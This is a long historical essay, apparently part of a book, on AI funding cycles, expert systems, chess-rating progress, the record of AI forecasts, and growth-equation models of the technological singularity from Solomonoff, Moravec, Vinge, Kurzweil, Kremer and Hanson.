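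*ALPAC* (Hutchins, 1996) reviews the 34-page report that the committee of that name published in 1966. Readers took about twice as long to read raw machine output as a good human translation. After including readers' time, the committee calculated that a human translator was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers. Having people correct the output did not help much. At one Air Force division, documents sent through the machine system took 109 days, while outside translators took at least 65. There was also no shortage of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 a month. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

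The committee also noticed that twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration read better than the output of systems ten years newer. Hutchins considers the comparison unfair, because the later systems had to translate whatever they received, while the demonstration handled only a restricted set of sentences. This restriction is also why the demonstration had misled people.

The committee put government spending on machine translation and related work at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the larger sum includes computer equipment, conferences and $59,000 for the committee itself. Most government support then ended, though the University of Texas continued its project until 1975. The committee had wanted some research on language to continue. A statement that the National Academies published with the report suggested $2.5–3 million a year for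 computational linguistics.

Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, to assess the field, and he gave himself two months. In the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), he approved of practical automation (category A) and computer models of the brain and nervous system (category C). He doubted the value of category B, the "bridge" meant to unite them, which mostly involved building robots. He found progress there even more disappointing than elsewhere. He blamed combinatorial explosion and noted that chess programs still played no better than human amateurs.

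An introduction to the *Lighthill report* describes it as an unbiased view of the field, but Haigh says the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. British academics and funders lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, until a review in 1982 led to new support. According to a summary of the report, Lighthill expected researchers to abandon category B within 25 years and categories A and C to merge into neighbouring fields. By 1998 the field had split into many specialities, but people were still building robots and calling the subject AI.

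In the United States, the military's Advanced Research Projects Agency, ARPA, had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. MIT received a $2.2 million grant in 1963, according to Techopedia. The agency asked for few specific results until 1973, when Congress barred it from funding research without a direct military purpose. Congress was reacting to the Vietnam War and the military's influence on universities, so the law would have hurt AI laboratories even if all their programs had worked.

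Many histories call the years from 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. Haigh argues that there was no such winter outside a few elite laboratories. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973 and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership of the whole society grew by less than half over nine years. These figures are good evidence that people kept entering the field, but joining a society takes little commitment, and the figures are weak evidence about research budgets. However, Muehlhauser found that by the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard human-level AI would be, and few experts discussed it in public as a medium-term prospect.

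### Expert systems and the crash of the late 1980s

Edward Feigenbaum's group at Stanford tried to capture what specialists know instead of looking for general methods of reasoning. Its program MYCIN diagnosed blood infections with a few hundred rules. One rule was roughly that if an organism does not take up a certain stain, is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

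MYCIN worked backward, much like the Logic Theorist. To identify an organism, it found the rules that drew conclusions about identity and checked their conditions. If other rules could establish a condition, the program tried those first, and if none settled it, the program prompted the doctor for the answer. When two rules supported the same conclusion, the program combined their strengths. Evidence of 0.6 and 0.4 together gave 0.76, because the second rule removed 40 percent of the remaining doubt. The program could also list the rules it had used, so a "knowledge engineer" could trace a mistake to its source and ask the specialist for a correction.

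XCON was the best advertisement for AI's commercial value. The program, which started with 480 rules, turned orders from the Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) customers into complete, compatible computer systems. DEC said XCON and a related program saved it more than $40 million a year. Other companies followed, and the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

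Expert systems were brittle because they had no knowledge beyond their rules. If a nurse typed a child's weight in the box for age, a diagnostic program could treat the child as a 70-year-old unless somebody had written a rule to catch the error. The systems were also expensive to keep up to date. Each new product required new rules, which could interfere with the old ones. A system with 480 rules has about 115,000 pairs that might conflict. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems. The company could afford this, since savings of $40 million would come to nearly $700,000 per staff member. Most customers had no application as valuable as XCON, and the systems, which were meant to replace scarce experts, required them to hire specialists who were even harder to find.

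Governments had joined the boom in response to Japan, which in 1981 announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. Feigenbaum warned that the United States would lose its computer industry unless the government invested heavily in expert systems, and Britain, Europe and the United States all started programmes. The Japanese researchers built parallel computers that ran programs written in formal logic. But by the time the project ended in 1992, at a cost of about $400 million, ordinary computers had become so fast that there was little demand for the special ones, and the Japanese government gave the software away.

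The makers of Lisp machines also lost their market because ordinary hardware improved rapidly. They sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers, but cheaper general-purpose workstations soon ran Lisp about as well. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987 and its larger rival Symbolics in 1993.

Some AI researchers foresaw the crash while the boom was still growing. The term "AI winter" comes from a panel at their own conference in 1984. Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the military's self-driving vehicles failed, Japan gave up, the start-ups collapsed and everyone renamed their projects to avoid the word AI. Most of this happened. The American defence agency abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and by 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often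 as at the peak.

The 1980s boom had little to do with superintelligence. Muehlhauser knows of only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on extrapolating trends in computing power. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, begun in the early 1980s, did aim at something like a takeoff. The plan was for people to spend about 2,000 person-years entering everyday knowledge by hand, after which Cyc would know enough to learn the rest by reading. Cyc eventually accumulated 30 million rules without reaching that threshold. Its failure is only weak evidence against thresholds in general, since systems that learn from text have been very successful without any hand-written knowledge, but it is a reason to distrust confident estimates of where a threshold lies.

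### Chess ratings and other measures of progress

Chess programs kept improving throughout the period. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75% over a series of games. Grace found that the best programs gained around 50 Elo points a year, with little interruption, from the 1960s until about 2008. The MIT program Mac Hack played at roughly 1,400 to 1,500 in 1967, the level of a competent club player. The best programs reached about 2,000 around 1980, and in 1983 Belle became the first to play at master level, 2,200.

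A forecaster in 1980 who expected another 50 points a year would have predicted a computer chess rating of 2,800 in 1996. Kasparov's rating was about 2,800, and Deep Blue beat him in May 1997. At 40 points a year, another estimate that Grace cites, the predicted year would have been 2000. Both rates were estimated in hindsight, which is easier than real forecasting. Still, the AI winter of the late 1980s made no visible difference to the trend, and computers went from master to world-champion strength during it.

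Steady progress in ratings looks sudden to anyone who checks only whether computers can beat the champion, because the answer stays "no" for decades and then abruptly becomes "yes". A program rated 2,000 scores about 1 percent against a champion rated 2,800. Eight years later, at 2,400, it scores 9 percent, and after another eight years, at 2,800, it scores 50 percent.

The ratings also bear on Good's argument that a machine as clever as Newton would cost only slightly more than one as clever as an average person. The engineer Ken Thompson had versions of Belle that searched to different depths play each other, and found that each extra level added about 200 points in the range from 1,400 to 2,000. At that rate, gaining 1,000 points by speed alone would take five extra levels. Each level requires six times the speed, so the computer would have to be nearly 8,000 times as fast, and in practice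 faster still, because the gains shrink above 2,000. In chess, at least, improving from competent amateur to champion takes vastly more computing power, and machines took thirty years to do it. Chess is a single skill, however, and other abilities may depend on computing power differently.

Faster computers account for about half of the gain in chess, and better programs for the rest. The Dartmouth organisers were therefore only half right to blame the programmers. Early AI researchers had hoped that learning what makes good chess possible would explain intelligence in general. But Deep Blue could only play chess, and it met Simon's first prediction mainly by searching 200 million positions a second on special hardware.

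Grace's study looked for the same kind of progress in six fields of algorithms.

| Field | What Grace found |
|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 5–15 percent better a year in recent competitions |
| Game playing | Chess: about 50 Elo points a year. Go: about one handicap stone a year for three decades |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades |
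| Physics simulations | About half of the improvement came from hardware |
| Operations research | Some optimisation programs doubled in speed each year on the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with faster recent progress in some vision tasks |

Better algorithms generally contributed 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, and improvements were mostly small and fairly smooth from year to year. Grace cautions that these cases may overstate typical progress, because people measure the things that are improving, and someone had drawn attention to the optimisation programs because they had sped up so much. Whether progress seems to accelerate also depends on the measure, since doubling a chess program's speed doubles the positions it examines but adds only a fixed number of rating points.

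Grace suggested that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. This estimate is a useful first guess, but it is based on the pace of human researchers, and Grace expected machine researchers to be more productive. The machine learning result was the first to go out of date. AI Impacts, the research group that republished the study, had noted by 2017 that progress in the field was much faster.

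### The track record of AI forecasts

In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reduced each of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive to a single date. The predictions often differed by fifty years, but the most popular answer was always 15 to 25 years away. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which did not support the sceptics' joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

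The study's famous conclusion that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions rested on a mistake, which Grace explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016). A column in Armstrong and Sotala's spreadsheet recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, but they read it as recording whether the person was an expert. As a result, Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again and found that 54 percent of people working specifically on general AI expected it in 10 to 25 years, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists.

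Armstrong and Sotala also observed that the 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest. This similarity is less damning than it sounds, because only people who had expected AI fairly soon could have been proved wrong by 2012. A prediction made in 1960 for the year 2050 could not yet have failed, however good or bad the reasoning behind it.

Muehlhauser also points out that about 70 percent of the individual forecasts in an edited version of the same collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists in the 1990s, and one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012. The collection is therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed. He found in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that long-range forecasts on other subjects were often too vague to score.

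Muehlhauser also asked whether he would have believed the optimists at the time. He thinks he might have if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the question and talked mainly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique of AI that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. He admits that hindsight makes it hard to judge what he would have believed. Dreyfus was criticizing the programming methods of the day, but he often wrote as though his arguments applied to all digital computers.

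Later forecasters have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Levermore (2023) checked a 2016 survey of AI experts and judged that AI had since progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at robotics and game playing.

The founders of AI overestimated how soon they would succeed, because they depended on a few rich sponsors who had to be persuaded that spectacular results were near, and because they were impressed by demonstrations that worked only on small problems. The sponsors relied on the same promises and demonstrations. When they were hopeful, they gave these too much weight, and when they were disappointed, they paid too little attention to the remaining research. The ALPAC report was right about the quality of machine translation in 1966, but that was a poor guide to what later research would achieve.

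Budgets and headlines are therefore bad measures of technical progress. An observer in 1990 who concluded from the failure of the expert-system companies that AI had stalled would have missed the rise in chess ratings and the work on neural networks. Researchers had found a practical way to train hidden layers in the 1980s, and they carried on through the AI winter under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition. Even with the chess ratings, the observer could not have predicted when machines would be able to hold a conversation or do research. Progress was steady on the tasks that people could measure, but nobody knew how many of those tasks lay between a chess program and a general intelligence.

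## From Good's argument to the technological singularity, 1983–2005

Good had given a reason to expect machines to keep designing better machines, but he had not estimated how fast. In the 1980s and 1990s several writers took a rate of progress from the computer industry, which had been making computing cheaper at a fairly steady pace since the 1940s. They used this trend to estimate when computers would be as powerful as the brain, and to work out what would happen to the trend once machines did the research.

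People call the trend Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, a future co-founder of Intel, noted that the density of circuits on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom thought the name should refer to the computing power an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, because computers can improve in ways other than denser chips. Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal over long periods. A millionfold gain takes about twenty doublings, or 20 years at Moore's first rate and 40 at his second.

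Moore's law has always depended on a great deal of human work. By the late 1990s a new chip took about 400 engineers, and the industry spent $20–30 billion a year on research.

### Ray Solomonoff's model of 1985

Ray Solomonoff, who had taken part in the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, worked out in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) what would happen if machines joined engineers in their work. Ord gives a simple version. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, and AI systems running on the faster chips then take over the research. They think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … never exceeds 4, because each doubling uses up half of the remaining time. The formula therefore gives infinite speed after four years.

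Solomonoff's own model is more gradual, because human computer scientists keep working with the help of purchased AI systems. Let *c* be the size of the whole research community, with the human part equal to 1, and let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on AI systems.

- dc/dt = Rx: the community grows faster when computing is cheaper.
- d(ln x)/dt = ac: computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger.

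Solomonoff chose *a* so that people working alone would double *x* every four years. The two equations combine into dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2. The square appears because the two effects reinforce each other, and it makes *c* infinite at a finite date for any positive spending. If a year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as all the human computer scientists, *c* becomes infinite in less than five years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes a little over 21, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

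Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so hardware equal to ten thousand brains, enough to match the world's computer scientists, would cost $100 billion. By 2025, after forty years of falling prices, the same hardware would cost $100 million. If someone then spent $10 million a year, the infinite point would come about 11 years later, around 2036. He thought the research community could well grow a hundredfold in that time. People would then have to absorb a century's worth of inventions, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, in a single year.

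AI companies now spend thousands of times more than $10 million a year on computers, but the timeline in Solomonoff's model begins only when a machine can do research about as well as a person. That depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he thought might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years. The model also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. This is a version of the premise missing from Good's argument, and the growing cost of chip research was already evidence against it.

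### The growth equation

The doublings of 2, 1 and 0.5 years are one case of a more general equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

*A* is some measure of machine ability, dA/dt is its growth rate, and *k* is a constant. The growth exponent *p* determines how much existing ability speeds up further progress. When *A* doubles, dA/dt is multiplied by 2^p.

- If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At *p* = 0, *A* rises in a straight line.
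- If *p* equals 1, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential: A = A0·e^(kt), where A0 is the starting level.
- If *p* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and growth is hyperbolic. At *p* = 2 each takes half as long, as in the simple version of Solomonoff's model.

To find the date at which a hyperbolic curve becomes infinite, put everything that involves *A* on one side, which gives A^(−p) dA = k dt. Integrating from the start then gives, for *p* above 1:

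1/A^(p−1) = 1/A0^(p−1) − k(p−1)t

The right-hand side shrinks steadily as time passes. As it approaches zero, *A* must grow without limit, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/(k(p−1)A0^(p−1))

The table applies the equation to a quantity that initially grows at a rate of 10 percent a year.

| Growth exponent *p* | First doubling | Thousandfold growth | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 9,990 years | Never |
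| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 612 years | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 69 years | Never |
| 1.01 | 6.9 years | 67 years | 1,000 years |
| 1.1 | 6.7 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 19 years | 20 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years |

The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through such cases in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that as the exponent *p* falls towards 1, the point at which growth becomes infinite moves further into the future, and it disappears only when *p* is exactly 1. In practice, an exponent of 1.01 is much the same as an exponent of 1, even though only 1.01 leads to infinity. The difference between 1.1 and 2 matters far more, but it would be hard to detect early, since the first doubling takes 6.7 years at 1.1 and 5 years at 2.

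No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before t*. By then, something it leaves out, such as the supply of energy or the time needed to build a factory, must limit growth. Solomonoff himself gave this warning. Ord has since shown that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) criticises economists who rule out exponents above 1 in these growth models only because they lead to infinite knowledge. Sandberg compares the models to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities and work very well away from them.

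Moravec had earlier modelled people and computers working side by side, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, people add to the world's knowledge at a steady pace, computers add to it in proportion to their speed, and each new piece of knowledge multiplies that speed. If people alone would double computer speed every two years, then nearly nine years before the speed becomes infinite, computers are only about 5 percent faster than they would have been without their own help. They are about 55 percent faster three years before that point and about ten times as fast three and a half months before it, so an observer of the chip industry would get very little warning.

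Moravec considered his assumption about knowledge too optimistic, because new ideas often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to them. He tried weaker assumptions and found that several still led to infinity. In *Re: Hans Moravec*, a message to a mailing list, Hal Finney (1999) pointed out that Moravec's forecasts had slipped. He also doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, since returns would diminish and coordination would become harder. Someone on the list replied that such exercises try to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. That complaint is fair, because the equations show what follows if returns stay high enough, but Moravec had no data on whether they would.

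### Vernor Vinge's singularity

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had used the word "singularity" to mean a point beyond which people could no longer understand the world, rather than infinite growth. His first published piece on the subject appeared in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, according to his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compares the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to the centre of a black hole. He thought science fiction writers were the first to run into this limit on understanding, because they could no longer write a realistic story about the far future.

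In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, ten years later, he described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a single intelligence.
- People become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman.
- Biologists improve the human brain.

Vinge suspected that improving people with computers would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. As of 2026, machines look much closer to superhuman intelligence than computer networks or enhanced people do.

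Only the biological route did not depend on better computers, and Vinge based his dates largely on the hardware trend. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The later date is still about four years away. In the failure scenario he described, engineers would be unable to automate the design of ever more complex chips, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, and no machine would ever wake up. Gains in the speed of individual processors did slow in the 2000s, but performance did not level off, because manufacturers ran many processors in parallel.

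Vinge expected a sudden takeoff. He thought the decisive step might surprise even the researchers, who would believe they were just adjusting some parameters, and he imagined the human era ending within months or days. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines that ran such simulations even faster to bring an equally large change. The analogy is weakest for problems that cannot be simulated well enough and require experiments.

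Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a qualitatively better mind. He doubted that a dog would gain any human insight from a thousand years of thinking. This leaves a gap in the hardware argument, because faster chips lead directly to weak superhumanity but not to strong superhumanity.

### How much computing power equals a brain

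In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the brain. He started from the retina, a patch of nerve tissue whose function is fairly well understood. It detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so doing the retina's work takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so doing the whole brain's work would take about 100 trillion instructions a second.

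This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. Moravec used Deep Blue as a check. He estimated that it had about a thirtieth of a brain's power, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his own brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of the fraction Kasparov used, so the agreement adds little support for the estimate.

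Moravec's account of his own forecasts, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), shows how the estimate grew. He had published the ten-year figure in the first row by 1978, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. Finney's message quotes the 1988 forecast.

| Date of forecast | Power of the brain, operations a second | When computers would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
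| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer before 2010; a $1,000 computer by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | Cheap machines in the 2020s |

Moravec's first forecast failed because nobody funded a programme on the scale of Apollo. His estimate of the brain's computing power later rose tenfold, but his date for a cheap machine that could match it hardly changed, because computing was also getting cheaper faster than he had expected. Finney noted that by 1999 Moravec was predicting human-level intelligence by 2040. That date was for the intelligence itself, whereas his earlier dates were only for sufficient hardware, so his forecast had slipped less than the dates suggest.

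Most of Moravec's colleagues had believed that hardware was not the problem. McCarthy, his adviser at Stanford, thought existing computers were fast enough and joked that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec replied that AI researchers had hardly benefited from Moore's law. They had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budgets had fallen about as fast as the price of computing, so their computers had stayed at around a million instructions a second, which he compared to the brainpower of an insect.

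Bostrom adopted this explanation in 1998 and took Moravec's 100 trillion operations a second as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied the number of neurons by the connections per neuron, the signals per second and the bits per signal, and got roughly 100,000 trillion. By Moore's law, the best supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

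Bostrom argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Even if nobody improved the software, a machine on hardware that doubled in speed every 18 months would soon think much faster than a person. At that rate, however, a thousandfold speed-up would take 15 years. He argued that progress could be faster because AI systems would help build better ones, funding would surge, and skills could easily be copied from one machine to another. He did not estimate how much time these would save. In 2008 he added that he had only been outlining the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it less than 50 percent likely.

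### How the hardware forecasts turned out

Computers reached the forecast speeds on time or early. By 2004 Virginia Tech had linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and performed over 10 trillion operations a second, which met Moravec's 1988 supercomputer forecast six years early. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed Bostrom's lower bound in 2005, and supercomputers passed his upper bound between 2016 and 2018. In 2022 a graphics card that cost about $1,600 could do about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to Moravec's target for a cheap machine, though arithmetic operations and computer instructions are not quite the same.

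Human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did. Bostrom reported no major breakthrough by 2005 or by 2008. His forecast for software was less accurate than his forecast for hardware. He made a "wild guess" that by about 2012 neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic methods of learning well enough to copy them. He also thought that backpropagation, the standard way to train a neural network with hidden layers, did not scale well beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train the leading AI systems, which are enormous networks.

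Moravec was still right that computing power mattered, because those networks would have been useless on the computers of 1980. But his figure covered only running a finished mind. Developers also have to train one, which takes thousands of processors working for months, and neither he nor Bostrom included this in their brain estimates.

### Yudkowsky, and the word "superintelligence"

Eliezer Yudkowsky was also writing about self-improving AI by this time, and Ord cites a 2001 work of his for the term "recursive self-improvement". Sandberg describes another of Yudkowsky's arguments, which does not depend on progress accelerating. If all adults scored between 100 and 104 on an intelligence scale, and machines gained one point a year starting from zero, the machines would look hopeless for a century and then pass every adult within four years.

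This is a good explanation of why people might be surprised, but the machines in the example would need another century to reach 200. The explanation also depends on the human range being narrow. In chess it was wide, since programs took thirty years to get from competent amateur to world champion.

During these years "superintelligence" replaced Good's "ultraintelligent machine". Among the writers lukeprog quotes, Julius Lukasiewicz used Good's phrase in 1974, and Good was still using it in 1982. Vinge quoted it in 1993, but his own terms were "superhuman intelligence" and sometimes "superintelligence". Bostrom then used "superintelligence" in a title and defined it. These texts place the change in the 1990s, but they are too few to date it exactly. The new word was also broader, because it covered things that are not machines, such as an enhanced human brain or a piece of cultured brain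 tissue.

### Ray Kurzweil's accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil believed that Moore's law was part of a much older pattern, which he called the law of accelerating returns. In evolution and in technology, each advance provides better tools for making the next. Success also attracts more resources, which speeds up progress further. Each technology eventually reaches its limits, but another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

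The history of computing up to the 1990s fitted this well. By Moravec's figures, the amount of computation a given sum could buy rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two. By the late 1990s it was about one year. It has since lengthened to roughly 20 months, based on Genewein and colleagues' estimate that the amount now grows by a factor of 1.5 each year. The industry also grew enormously while the doubling time was falling, so the acceleration may have come as much from more people and money as from better tools.

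Despite his association with the singularity, Kurzweil did not expect growth to head for infinity. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec he said it was hard to justify an exponent above 1, and he preferred

dA/dt = kA log A

He reasoned that as a network gains users, it serves more people and each user also gets a little more out of it, with the benefit per user proportional to the logarithm of the number of users. Under this equation, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. If *A* rises from 10 to 100 in the first decade, it reaches 10,000 after the second, 100 million after the third and 10 million billion after the fourth. Growth of this kind eventually overtakes every exponential curve, but *A* remains finite at every date.

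Kurzweil's other reason was that a finite world could not contain infinite knowledge, an argument Sandberg criticises economists for making. Sandberg also criticises Kurzweil's earlier model, in which computing resources grow at a steady exponential rate regardless of how much knowledge grows. If new knowledge made those resources grow even slightly faster, the model would again reach infinity in a finite time.

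### Nine meanings of "singularity"

By 2009 Sandberg could list nine meanings of "technological singularity". The table shows where the survey places the main authors.

| Author | What the singularity is | Growth in the author's model |
|---|---|---|
| Good, Yudkowsky | An intelligence explosion | No growth equation |
| Vinge | A horizon beyond which people cannot predict | No growth equation |
| Solomonoff, Moravec | Accelerating change through self-improving technology | Infinite at a finite date |
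| Kurzweil | Accelerating change | Faster than exponential, never infinite |
| Theodore Modis | The point where growth starts to slow | An S-shaped curve |

These writers could easily argue about different claims without realizing it. Evidence that chips are improving more slowly weakens Kurzweil's argument but has little bearing on Good's, which concerns a machine that nobody had yet built. Sandberg also found a "notable lack" of models of an intelligence explosion itself. Solomonoff and Moravec had modelled faster computers and larger research communities, but not minds that were better at thinking.

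### Curves through chosen milestones

Kurzweil and others also tried to show acceleration by plotting great events, such as the origin of life, the first tools and the first computers, and measuring the gaps between them. Modis collected turning points from many sources and concluded that the growth of complexity was about halfway through an S-shaped curve and would soon slow down. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of great changes was doubling every decade. Milestones that can support both conclusions are not much of a guide to the future. Gerald Hawkins used only five data points to derive a series of mental revolutions converging on 2053.

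Sandberg gives several reasons for distrusting such plots. People know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, they can choose milestones that fit their expectations, and those who already believe in a singularity are the most likely to fit a curve that contains one. Suppose someone lists one great event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between events shrink tenfold each time, so the events seem to converge on the present. A historian in 1500 or 1900 could have made an equally convincing list that converged on that year.

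Population figures leave much less room for choice, but a curve that fit them well proved no more reliable. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. After about 1970 the population grew more slowly than the curve predicted, and on the predicted date there were a little over eight billion people.

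## Economic history as evidence about sudden change, 1993–2021

Von Foerster's hyperbola described two thousand years of population growth but did not explain it. The economist Michael Kremer offered an explanation in 1993, and other researchers later used economic history to judge whether growth might speed up dramatically again. Nobody has seen machines surpass people, but the economy has grown far faster since the Industrial Revolution than it did among early farmers, whose numbers grew far faster than those of foragers. If those changes were abrupt, another abrupt change would be less surprising.

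### Kremer's model of people and ideas

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) starts from the fact that any number of people can use the same idea. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand farmers copy it or a million do. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

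Let *N* be the population and *A* the level of technology, with a fixed amount of land.

- Output is A·N^α, where α is below 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less.
- Population grows until income per person falls to subsistence. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones, and a 1 percent rise in *A* raises *N* by 1/(1 − α) percent.
- Technology grows at the rate gN, where *g* is each person's inventiveness.

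Together, these imply that the population grows at a rate of gN/(1 − α). This rate doubles whenever the population doubles, so growth is hyperbolic, with an exponent of 2.

Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990. In his best-fitting line, the growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people. The table compares this line with some of his data.

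| Date | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.034% | 0.003% |
| 1000 BC | 50 | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates, or 62 percent when longer periods get more weight. The higher figure depends mostly on the last few centuries. In 5000 BC the population was growing about thirteen times as fast as the line predicts, but both rates are so close to zero that the error hardly affects the fit.

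Kremer's second test compared five regions that had been cut off from each other for thousands of years before 1500, so their inventors could not share ideas. Those that started with more people had more advanced technology by 1500, in exactly the order the model predicts. The chance of getting that order at random is 1 in 120. But population may not have been the cause, since Eurasia also seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia did.

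The rule stopped working in the 1960s, when population growth began to slow even though the population was still rising. Kremer showed that a more general version of the model can allow for this. If technology improves faster than the population can grow, people become richer, and if richer people have fewer children, population growth eventually slows. Ideas can keep accumulating, but they no longer lead to more people who can think of new ones.

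### Hanson's three growth modes

Robin Hanson thought the same history might consist of a few long periods of steady exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted such periods to estimates of world output over two million years. For most of that time, output is essentially the population multiplied by a subsistence income. He named the three periods hunting, farming and industry, and used the growth of animal brains as an earlier period for comparison.

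| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting (foraging) | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is much shorter than any the world economy has achieved. Hanson attributed this to the transition to industry still being under way. He combined the old economy *x* and the new economy *y* with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), in which *a* controls how sharp the change is. At a = 1 the two add up. Growth switches to the faster mode quickly when *a* is large and very gradually when *a* is near zero. The best-fitting value of *a* was 2.4 for farming, a sharp transition, and 0.094 for industry, a very smooth one.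 Hanson suggested that farming had competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories supplied farmers with better tools.

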